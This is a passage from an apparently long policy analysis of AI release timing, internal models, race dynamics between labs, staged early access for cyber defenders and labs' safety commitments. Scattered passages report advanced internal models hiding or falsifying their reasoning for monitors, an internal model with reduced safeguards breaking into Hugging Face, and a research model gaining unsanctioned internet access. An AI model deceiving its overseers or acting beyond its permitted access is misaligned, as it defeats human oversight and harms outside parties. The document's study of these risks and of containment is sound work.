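The effect of these announcements on AI sales should be measurable. Usage data from a service such as Vercel's could show whether use of Opus 5.5 and Astra grew more slowly than expected between 28 October and 8 November, when customers knew about Carbon but most could not use it. Dranove and Gandal took the same approach, but this study would have daily data and many more launches to compare. If customers barely react, labs probably announce models early mainly to impress investors, recruits and rivals.

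### Publishing test results before setting a date

Labs could make it a norm to publish a model's test results before announcing its release date. Testers would then have no public deadline to meet. Customers and outside researchers could also read the results before using the model, whereas some labs in 2025 published safety documents weeks after launch.

The norm might also make launching first less valuable, because a lab with strong results would get some of the credit before release. Labs would then have less reason to hurry, as in the earlier example of two labs.

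But rivals would also see the results. They could infer from a high score that a launch is probably near, and those with a model almost ready may hurry to release it first. Labs might also race to publish, and rush the tests themselves, if the first to post a winning score gets the attention. Carbon's twelve days in first place suggest that this attention can be valuable even with few users.

The norm would probably relieve more pressure than it added if developers published safety test results before launch and held capability scores until then. The two are hard to separate completely, since rivals can also learn how capable a model is from a report that it has dangerous hacking skills. Executives would also have to avoid mentioning release dates, because a hint that a model is coming "next month" gives the testers a deadline again.

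## Slower releases and slower development

People who want AI companies to slow down may want either longer intervals between public releases or slower development, and a lab can do one without the other. Longer intervals give users, testers and governments more time with each model. Slower development means that the labs' best models improve more slowly, whether or not the public can use them.

Suppose a lab's best model improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent rate at the frontier, and the lab releases its newest version every two months. The table shows what changes if the lab instead releases every six months, develops at half the speed, or does both.

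| Case | Points gained per year | Months between releases | Jump at each release | Average gap between best and public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 14 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Only releases slow | 14 | 6 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Only development slows | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both slow | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A longer interval between releases adds a fixed delay. In the example, the public model goes from an average of one month behind the lab's best model to three, and stays there. Slower development causes a delay that grows over time. After a year at half speed, the lab is six months behind where it would have been, and after two years it is a year behind.

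### What each case would mean

If neither releases nor development slows, people who misuse AI get a stronger model every two months, and so do the people defending against them. Lab staff have little time to understand one model before they start using the next, so accidents become more likely. But the public can see roughly what AI can do, because the model on sale is close to the best one the lab has. Revenue is probably highest in this case, at least until a serious accident.

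If only releases slow, outsiders have to wait longer to misuse the newest abilities. The risk of accidents inside the lab does not fall, because staff use the same models on the same dates as before. The public and most officials know less about what exists, and each launch brings a jump three times as large. The lab loses some sales to rivals that release sooner, but it still benefits from using the model internally. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" in a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Sottiaux said the model had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

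If development slows but releases don't, the abilities available for misuse grow more slowly, and the lab has more time to find faults in each model before building a stronger one. The public sees almost everything the lab has, in small steps. The lab can still sell cheaper and more polished versions of its models, and it spends less on research. But a lab that slows down alone may lose the few very large customers who pay for the best model available.

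If both releases and development slow, misuse and accidents inside labs grow more slowly, and outsiders also wait longer for each model. The jumps are larger than today's in this example only because the interval triples while development speed halves. If speed fell to a third of today's, each jump would stay at 2.3 points. The public is still three months behind, as it is when only releases slow, but three months of development adds half as much capability. This case is the worst for revenue, because customers get fewer reasons to pay more.

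### Models that labs keep to themselves

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Researchers said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

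OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic, which paused general releases of new frontier models a few days later, answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. One of the incidents Mills mentions supports this, because unreleased models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

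The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* gives a rough measurement of the gap, using a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic. From late February to late September 2026, the company's best internal model was about 5 points ahead of its best public one on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Scores on that version rose by 15.5 points a year up to Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Five points therefore equals about four months of progress at the old rate, or two months at the new one.

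That is less dramatic than the Axios report suggests, but the two may not conflict. The chart ends two months before the report and dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by a small team. An index can also hide a large gain in one field. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

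Outsiders have few ways to check on a lab's unreleased models. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's, even during its assessment. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. If so, disclosing more about internal models to the public could speed up rivals. But secrecy leaves rivals to guess how far ahead a lab is, which can change how hard they race.

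In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Patel (2026) expects the gap between labs' internal and public models to widen. A public launch takes work that research doesn't need, such as building filters against misuse, arranging secure access with cloud companies and training the model to make slides. Labs may also fear a political reaction if each launch threatens more jobs. And if progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in capability. Patel thinks a leading lab will care less about sales today than about being first to build superhuman AI. But today's sales help pay for the chips that research needs, so a lab would find it hard to stop releasing models for long.

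Patel also argues that a model whose safeguards are too weak for the public is too dangerous to use for building its successor, and wants labs to release each model at least 90 days before they use it that way. The argument is strong for a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, because that danger comes from the model itself and is greatest inside the lab. It is weaker for misuse, because a lab can screen and monitor a few thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of users. A model that would help a stranger build a weapon may therefore be reasonably safe for employees to use. Patel overlooks this difference in calling the problems of public release a subset of the problems of internal use.

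### Why defenders need longer than attackers

Longer intervals give outside testers time to find dangers that take weeks to appear. Staged releases can also let defenders use a model before attackers can. This matters in cybersecurity because fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The shipped patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

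*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. A lab decides how long defenders will have a new model to themselves, and then an attacker and a defender race week by week. Each works on one step at a time, and their chance of completing it in a given week depends on the AI model they are using. If that chance is p, the step takes 1/p weeks on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs an average of 1/0.22 weeks to find a flaw and 1/0.14 to write the exploit, or 11.7 weeks in all. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases, assuming one flaw and an attacker who can't take the shortcut of studying a patch.

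| Models in use | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides upgrade, the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks, even though the defender also gets faster. When only the defender upgrades, the patch ships first. Users then take another nine weeks to install it, and in the model, better AI does not shorten that wait.

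The installation time comes from real data on companies, which took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The weekly probabilities are much less reliable. Landolt and colleagues asked five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, to estimate them from benchmark results and the labs' own documents. There are no public data on what a delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of costs and picked one at which the best delay was neither zero nor the maximum.

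Under those assumptions, and with two flaws to fix, the best plan for Mythos Preview was to give only defenders access for the first 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. With one flaw to fix, the best period was 12 weeks. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. Even after that release, Fable 5's safeguards may have kept attackers from using its full hacking ability.

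Landolt and colleagues also report that early access for defenders beat both immediate release and no release in 80% to 95% of their tests, depending on the upgrade. For each of four upgrades from one model to a stronger one, they drew 150 sets of probabilities from the spread of the panel's estimates and solved the game again. The upgrade to Mythos Preview gave the 95% figure. The result therefore holds despite disagreement within the panel. These percentages are not the chance that early access would work in reality, because every draw used the same rules and the same penalty for delay, and the panel's five copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

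### Which users a delay holds back

The head start disappears if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. They might steal one, train their own on a hosted model's answers, or download one with published weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides users into three groups: capable attackers such as states and organized criminals, casual attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and the many organizations and volunteers who defend software.

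In Commey's model, members of each group find a substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of the capable attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so the delay holds back a larger share of defenders. Casual attackers rarely look for substitutes, so the delay holds back nearly all of them.

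Early access for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before the public release and before capable attackers find a substitute. If defenders do this at a rate of m per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and early access lasts T years, the chance of success is m/(m + λ) × (1 − e^(−(m + λ)T)). Commey assumes m = 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. The chance of success is then 33% with nine weeks of early access, 58% with 24 weeks, and only 72% even with no time limit. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers three months, the chance with a full year of early access is 11%.

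Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they do not show how often each policy would be best in practice. An ordinary launch by OpenAI or Anthropic falls between Commey's policies, since anyone can pay to use the model but the lab can watch for misuse and cut off users.

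Real substitutes seem to arrive within about half a year. Epoch AI's lag for models with published weights is four months if an open model only has to score not clearly worse, and six months if it has to score higher. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Commey, put the lag for hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in 2025. The lag can be much longer for a particular defender. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which a small hospital can't afford, though a state can.

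Both measures also start from the release of a closed model. If open developers learn partly by training on that model's answers, a later release will delay the open substitute as well. A lab would then gain more from waiting than would be expected from a lag of four to seven months.

Safeguards can hinder defenders even after a model is released. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the commercial models it tried refused to analyze the attacker's commands because the material looked like an attack. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own computers. OpenAI says the break-in was carried out mainly by an internal research model running with reduced safeguards during tests. That model did harm outside OpenAI even though nobody outside the company could use it.

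### Four objections to waiting

*Delay withholds benefits.* This is true if the new model can do something useful that the old one can't and people have no substitute. The loss is the extra benefit the new model would have provided during the delay, so it is small for a minor update and large for a model like Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used that model before its public release to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. The best reply to the objection is that a lab can give early access, as in this case, to the people who would do the most good with a model. But someone has to choose those people, and small organizations are easy to miss. Commey adds that a lab may restrict access more than is good for society, because restriction protects its revenue.

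*Larger jumps are harder to absorb.* This objection assumes that labs keep developing between releases, and that people cope better with many small changes than with a few big ones. At 14 points a year, models released seven months apart would each score about 8 points higher than the last, roughly the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Large jumps can also happen at short intervals. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

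People would have more time to adapt to each jump, since seven points every six months is the same yearly change as 2.3 points every two months. That time is much more useful if people know what is coming, so the reply is strongest when labs publish test results or offer previews during the wait. If labs slow development in proportion to releases, the jumps do not grow.

*Public use reveals faults that testing misses.* A fault that appears once in a million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations, but it would appear about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. The objection holds only if someone notices and reports the fault, and the lab can repair it before it does serious harm.

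A staged release keeps most of this benefit. If the lab gives the model to 1% of its users, they hold 100,000 conversations a day and have a 95% chance of running into the fault within a month. This works only if the preview users resemble the public, which selected security experts don't. Neither approach is safe for faults that could cause a catastrophe the first time they appear, or for models whose weights the lab has published, since it cannot recall them.

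*Less careful developers catch up.* This argument assumes that rivals keep going at full speed, that they are less careful, and that the leader's delay reduces its lead. The third assumption is mostly false if the leader slows only its releases. It loses customers and attention, but because it keeps developing, its best model stays as far ahead as before. Its lead may even be larger than Epoch AI's comparison suggests, because that comparison leaves out unreleased models.

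The objection is much stronger against slowing development. Epoch AI found that the best open models were about 8 points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If the closed labs stopped improving while the open developers kept gaining 14 points a year, the open models would catch up in about seven months. If the closed labs went at half speed, it would take about 14 months. The open developers may slow down too, if they depend on learning from closed models. Being behind is not evidence that a developer is less careful, so each one has to be judged separately. The best reply to the objection is that a leader can use part of its lead for safety work, but a lead of a few months allows only one short delay unless its rivals also slow down.

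## When competing labs would choose to slow down

Whether a leading lab's rivals would also slow down depends partly on what they stand to lose. If an AI catastrophe would ruin every lab, even one that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful. In the earlier preemption game, by contrast, a lab that hurries mainly harms its own product. Economists have built several models of when the risk of catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being ahead.

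These models are about how fast labs develop, so they bear on release dates only indirectly.

### Cutting precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random, and each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

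The table applies their formulas to teams whose capability ranges from 0 to 1.5. With full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and with half enmity, half as bad.

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

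*Chance of disaster*

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely, though extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took no shortcuts. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team without that information has less reason to.

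*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, in this case while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all kinds of mental work. It finds that if the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. It also finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

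*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) explains why firms might rationally race towards a loss. Suppose that whichever of two labs deploys AGI first gains 50 on average, but both labs lose 100 on average from the risk of catastrophe. The first lab ends up with 50 − 100 = −50 and the other with −100. Going first is better by 50, and would still be if the catastrophe were ten times as bad, because both labs bear the same loss whichever goes first.

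Tan suggests making the deploying lab liable for harm, or making labs share the prize. In the example, an equal split gives each lab 25 − 100 = −75 whichever goes first, so neither gains by hurrying. Liability works only if a lab expects to pay, and nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

The cancellation depends on one lab deploying regardless of what the other does. If a lab's restraint would lead its rival to hold back too, the lab is choosing between −50 and 0, and the catastrophe affects its decision again. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to each other either, because each chooses its precautions only once.

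### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can each see how capable the other is and respond at any time by changing their development speed, from zero up to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at less than the labs' maximum speed. There is no risk while both labs are at or below the threshold. While either is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both labs' profits can happen at any time.

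Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A lab that races always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a lab that is behind develops at full speed to catch up, while the leader may go some distance above the threshold and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the labs are level with each other and with the threshold, both develop only as fast as safety improves.

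Suppose a year of full-speed development adds 30% to a lab's own profits and takes 20% from its rival's, and safety improves at half the labs' maximum speed. A lab that slows to that speed gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows too, the lab avoids losing 10 points to the rival, so slowing together costs each lab only 5 points. In return, they avoid the risk of disaster. If that risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three possibilities.

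| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race, because even slowing together costs more than it saves |
| 5% to 15% | Either both race or both pace |
| Above 15% | Pacing is stable and constant racing is not |

"Stable" here means that neither lab can gain by changing its plan alone. In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the labs' maximum, α is the gain from a lab's own development and β is the damage from its rival's.

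In the middle range, both labs would be better off pacing, but a lab that slows alone loses ground to a rival that keeps racing. One way to sustain pacing is for each lab to threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. If the labs have reason to believe that each will slow if the other does, this threat can keep them both pacing without an outside penalty.

Profit-seeking labs may still accept a risk that society would not. In the example, labs race when the risk of disaster is 4% a year, although the chance of disaster reaches one in three within ten years. The only harm included in the model is the labs' own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that labs that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to slow down.

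Faster safety research reduces the growth that labs give up by pacing. If safety improves at 80% of the labs' maximum speed, the boundaries in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. However, pacing may never begin if safety is already far behind. The leader would lose growth for a long time while waiting for safety to catch up, and the risk would continue during the wait, so it prefers to keep racing.

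### When rivals can't see internal models

In another version of the model, each lab sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys an AI model. A lab that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if both then race. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, assuming labs discount future profits at 20% a year.

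| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any length |

Labs that keep finished models to themselves for longer could therefore make it harder for the whole industry to develop slowly. A rule that lengthened the time before release might have this effect even if it worked as intended. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting evaluators from outside groups such as METR work inside labs and report on unreleased models, so that rivals can learn about them before release.

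At a yearly risk of 6%, pacing could continue even if labs' internal models led their public ones by two to four months, as Anthropic's did in 2026. But the profit figures in the example are invented, so this result is little evidence about real labs. The analysis also assumes that an internal AI model causes no harm before deployment, which the break-in at Hugging Face contradicts.

### Slow detection and distrust

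*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two labs that stop permanently instead of slowing down. The danger comes only from development, so it ends once both have stopped. Even a lab with no rival would develop up to some point. Rivalry can carry the labs past that point, but only up to a limit if they can observe each other perfectly. At that limit, a lab would rather stop than continue alone, so each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

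If a lab learns late that its rival has stopped, it may keep developing in the meantime, and the lab that stopped falls behind while still facing the danger. In one of the paper's examples, if the rates are taken as yearly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome when the average delay is longer than 15 years. The threshold is that high because the example assumes extreme danger, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of development. Labs facing less danger would need to detect a rival's stop sooner.

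Distrust does more damage. Suppose each lab in the same example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop.

| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 years | Labs willing to stop may do so immediately, or race forever |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both labs always race until disaster |
| Under 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and willing labs may again stop immediately |

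Faster detection at first makes it harder for labs to stop together, because it makes waiting less dangerous. Two labs that plan to stop on the same day are each tempted to continue until they can confirm that the other has stopped. Waiting is too dangerous if confirmation takes years, but it becomes worthwhile if confirmation takes one year, and then the plan fails. When detection is faster still, a lab can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

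This is a weak argument against openness. In the example, faster detection does harm only if each lab thinks the chance that its rival would stop is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range faster detection only helps, and below about 5% no speed of detection prevents a race. Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance is safest also applies poorly to labs that can change course, because the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned by cooperating.

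The limit on racing depends on the labs stopping permanently and on the danger ending when they stop. If they can restart, the threat of restarting might lead them to race for longer or to stop earlier. If existing models remain dangerous after the labs stop, the growth of the risk restrains the labs, rather than its current level. Labs that already face a severe risk may then race for longer, because they have less left to lose.

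### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce risk before a lab would accept it. In the model, three identical labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. At the end, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and all three share the rest equally. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab leaves all three with nothing.

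If all three labs delay by one month, the total risk falls by an amount V. Gan measures total risk by adding up the monthly rates, so a V of 1% means the total falls by 0.01.

If only one lab delays, it removes a third of V, because the other two remain as dangerous as before. Waiting a month for its payoff lowers the payoff's value to the lab by 0.25%. Falling a month behind also lowers the lab's chance of the prize by about 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points, which is 5% of its original one-in-three chance. The prize makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, so this lowers the expected payoff by another 2.5%. The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%.

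Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. The month removes the whole of V, and no lab's chance of the prize changes, so delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. In general, the conditions are:

- racing lab: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π
- common rule: V ≥ r

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With Gan's values, the racing condition is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month, 33 times the condition under a common rule.

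| Case | Share of computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Even a research share of 0.06% would then be more than their original total. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, the same share would lengthen the period much more.

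### One careful lab, more labs and shared findings

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is just over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A milder cut to 10% gives a similar fraction, 30%. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

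Each lab is less willing to wait when there are more labs. To delay by a month, a lab requires a reduction in risk of 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the highest the model allows. These figures assume that each new lab takes over part of a fixed total risk. If each new lab adds its own risk instead, labs may do less research as more enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five labs.

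Publishing research findings would have the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan calls this open source, but it requires much more than publishing model weights. Any delay in publication would give the lab that made the finding some head start, and labs could keep their most valuable findings secret. The model leaves out the benefit to foreign rivals.

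A common rule also has to deal with cheating, because a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of the prize. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies this problem for a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind. If that country breaks the agreement at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it breaks the agreement two years later, it needs less than six months, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. As the pause goes on, the leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or after 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

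### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and chose the value of κ that produces this result. The 8.25% therefore shows how strong the incentive to race would have to be under these assumptions, not how strong it is. If the prize were only a quarter of the industry's value and κ stayed the same, racing labs would use about 8% of their computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

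The gap between racing and a common rule is smaller when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only for a risk reduction of at least 1.7%, about seven times what the common rule requires. The common rule then raises the research share to 0.72%, which shortens the period from 69 months to about 48 by Gan's formula. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even if a lottery decided the prize.

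Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though not specifically for development at full speed. If the true risk is that low, a fast race can be explained without the prize. But racing labs would still go faster than they would under a common rule, because each counts only part of the danger it creates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a low enough risk makes racing more profitable for both labs than pacing together.

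Both models depend heavily on safety improving while labs delay advances in capabilities. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the later risk. Without any such progress, delay in Gan's model only prolongs the danger, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require them to. If researchers need the newest AI systems to learn how to make them safe, both models probably exaggerate the benefit of waiting.

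Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model differ on how better safety research affects the race. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Gan expects safety audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 to have much the same effect, reducing risk without slowing the labs down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the labs give up less speed. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger in practice.

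In Gan's model, labs also choose one research share and keep it throughout. None can punish a rival for speeding up, so a voluntary promise to slow down is bound to fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can respond to each other, and some pace themselves without a binding rule. The claim that voluntary restraint never lasts therefore depends on assuming that labs can't respond. But a promise still achieves little if rivals can't see whether the lab is keeping it, or don't change their own speed in response.

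Gan also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race. Including it could make slowing down more or less attractive, because chips used for research can't serve customers, but better models bring in more revenue. Fudenberg and Koh include profits throughout but no development costs, so the labs in their model save nothing by slowing down. Real labs spend heavily on chips and staff, so a joint slowdown might be more attractive to them than it is in the model.

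The assumption that labs are identical is the hardest to defend. The limit on racing under perfect observation extends to any number of labs, but only if all of them would stop once the others had. A lab that doubts the danger, or is so far behind that it has little to lose, may carry on. The leader can be somewhat patient, because a lab that learns mostly from the leader slows down as it gets close and has less left to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, this slowdown is why catching up with a leader that has stopped advancing takes 12 months instead of six. A lab that makes most of its own discoveries would catch up sooner.

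## Promises by single labs and shared norms

A lab that wants its rivals to slow down can start by promising to slow down itself. A unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. For example, a lab might promise not to start a new training run before January. A conditional commitment begins or ends when a specified event happens, such as a model failing a safety test or a rival releasing a stronger model. A norm is a practice that labs follow because staff, customers and other labs expect it.

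A lab that promises to wait unless a rival moves ahead starts waiting immediately, whereas a lab that promises to wait once its rivals do may never start. If every lab makes the second promise, all of them can keep it without slowing down.

### What makes a promise believable

Rivals have little reason to rely on a lab's promise unless it has a clear trigger, outsiders can see whether the lab keeps it, and breaking it carries a penalty. The penalty can be smaller if outsiders are more likely to detect a violation. Suppose a lab would gain 10 by secretly breaking a promise. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, only a penalty above 50 will deter the lab, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If they have an 80% chance, a penalty above 12.5 is enough.

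Promises about releases are easy to check because launches are public, but outsiders can't see a training run or what a lab's staff do with an unreleased model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for internal use that starts with a step an auditor could check. The lab would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the lab could not swap in a newer model and claim it had already waited.

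The auditor would still need to know which model the staff were using. Labs also save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so the rule has to define which checkpoints start a new wait. In annawang's version of the rule, a wait begins when any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A lab that improves its models in small steps could argue for a long time about whether a checkpoint is substantially more capable.

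### The 2023 letter and the labs' safety frameworks

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's launch, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No lab paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own lab, xAI, that July.

Release dates could not have shown which labs complied with the six-month pause. GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year, so no stronger model would have come out in those six months whether or not labs had stopped training. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but no outsiders had the access they needed to verify it.

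Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers would have had little to study in the extra time, because the models of that year could not act as agents in any coherent way or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

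Most leading labs have since published safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these set capability thresholds, such as being able to help develop biological weapons, and commit labs to test whether a model is close to one. If it is, the lab has to protect the weights better and add safeguards before deployment. This can delay a release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests.

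Some frameworks also make a lab's commitments depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's own measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

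In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one lab's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But under these clauses, a single careless release could loosen the rules at several labs. A promise that binds only the leader is also fragile when the lead changes every few weeks, because a lab can often say that someone else is ahead.

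### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

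OpenAI's September pause was a response to an accident, so it is little evidence of whether the company would keep a promise made in advance. The pause did lead to stronger containment, a greater benefit than eleven days of delay alone would bring.

OpenAI kept launching models throughout. Astra came out 16 days after the August announcement, and two cheaper GPT-6 models followed on 22 September, two days after the most capable models stopped training. These launches presumably relied on work OpenAI had already finished.

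OpenAI's rivals also kept launching models while its training was on hold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The short pause did not visibly slow either lab, but the launches aren't evidence that they took advantage of it, because they had probably set the dates earlier and may not have known about the pause.

### Anthropic's promises

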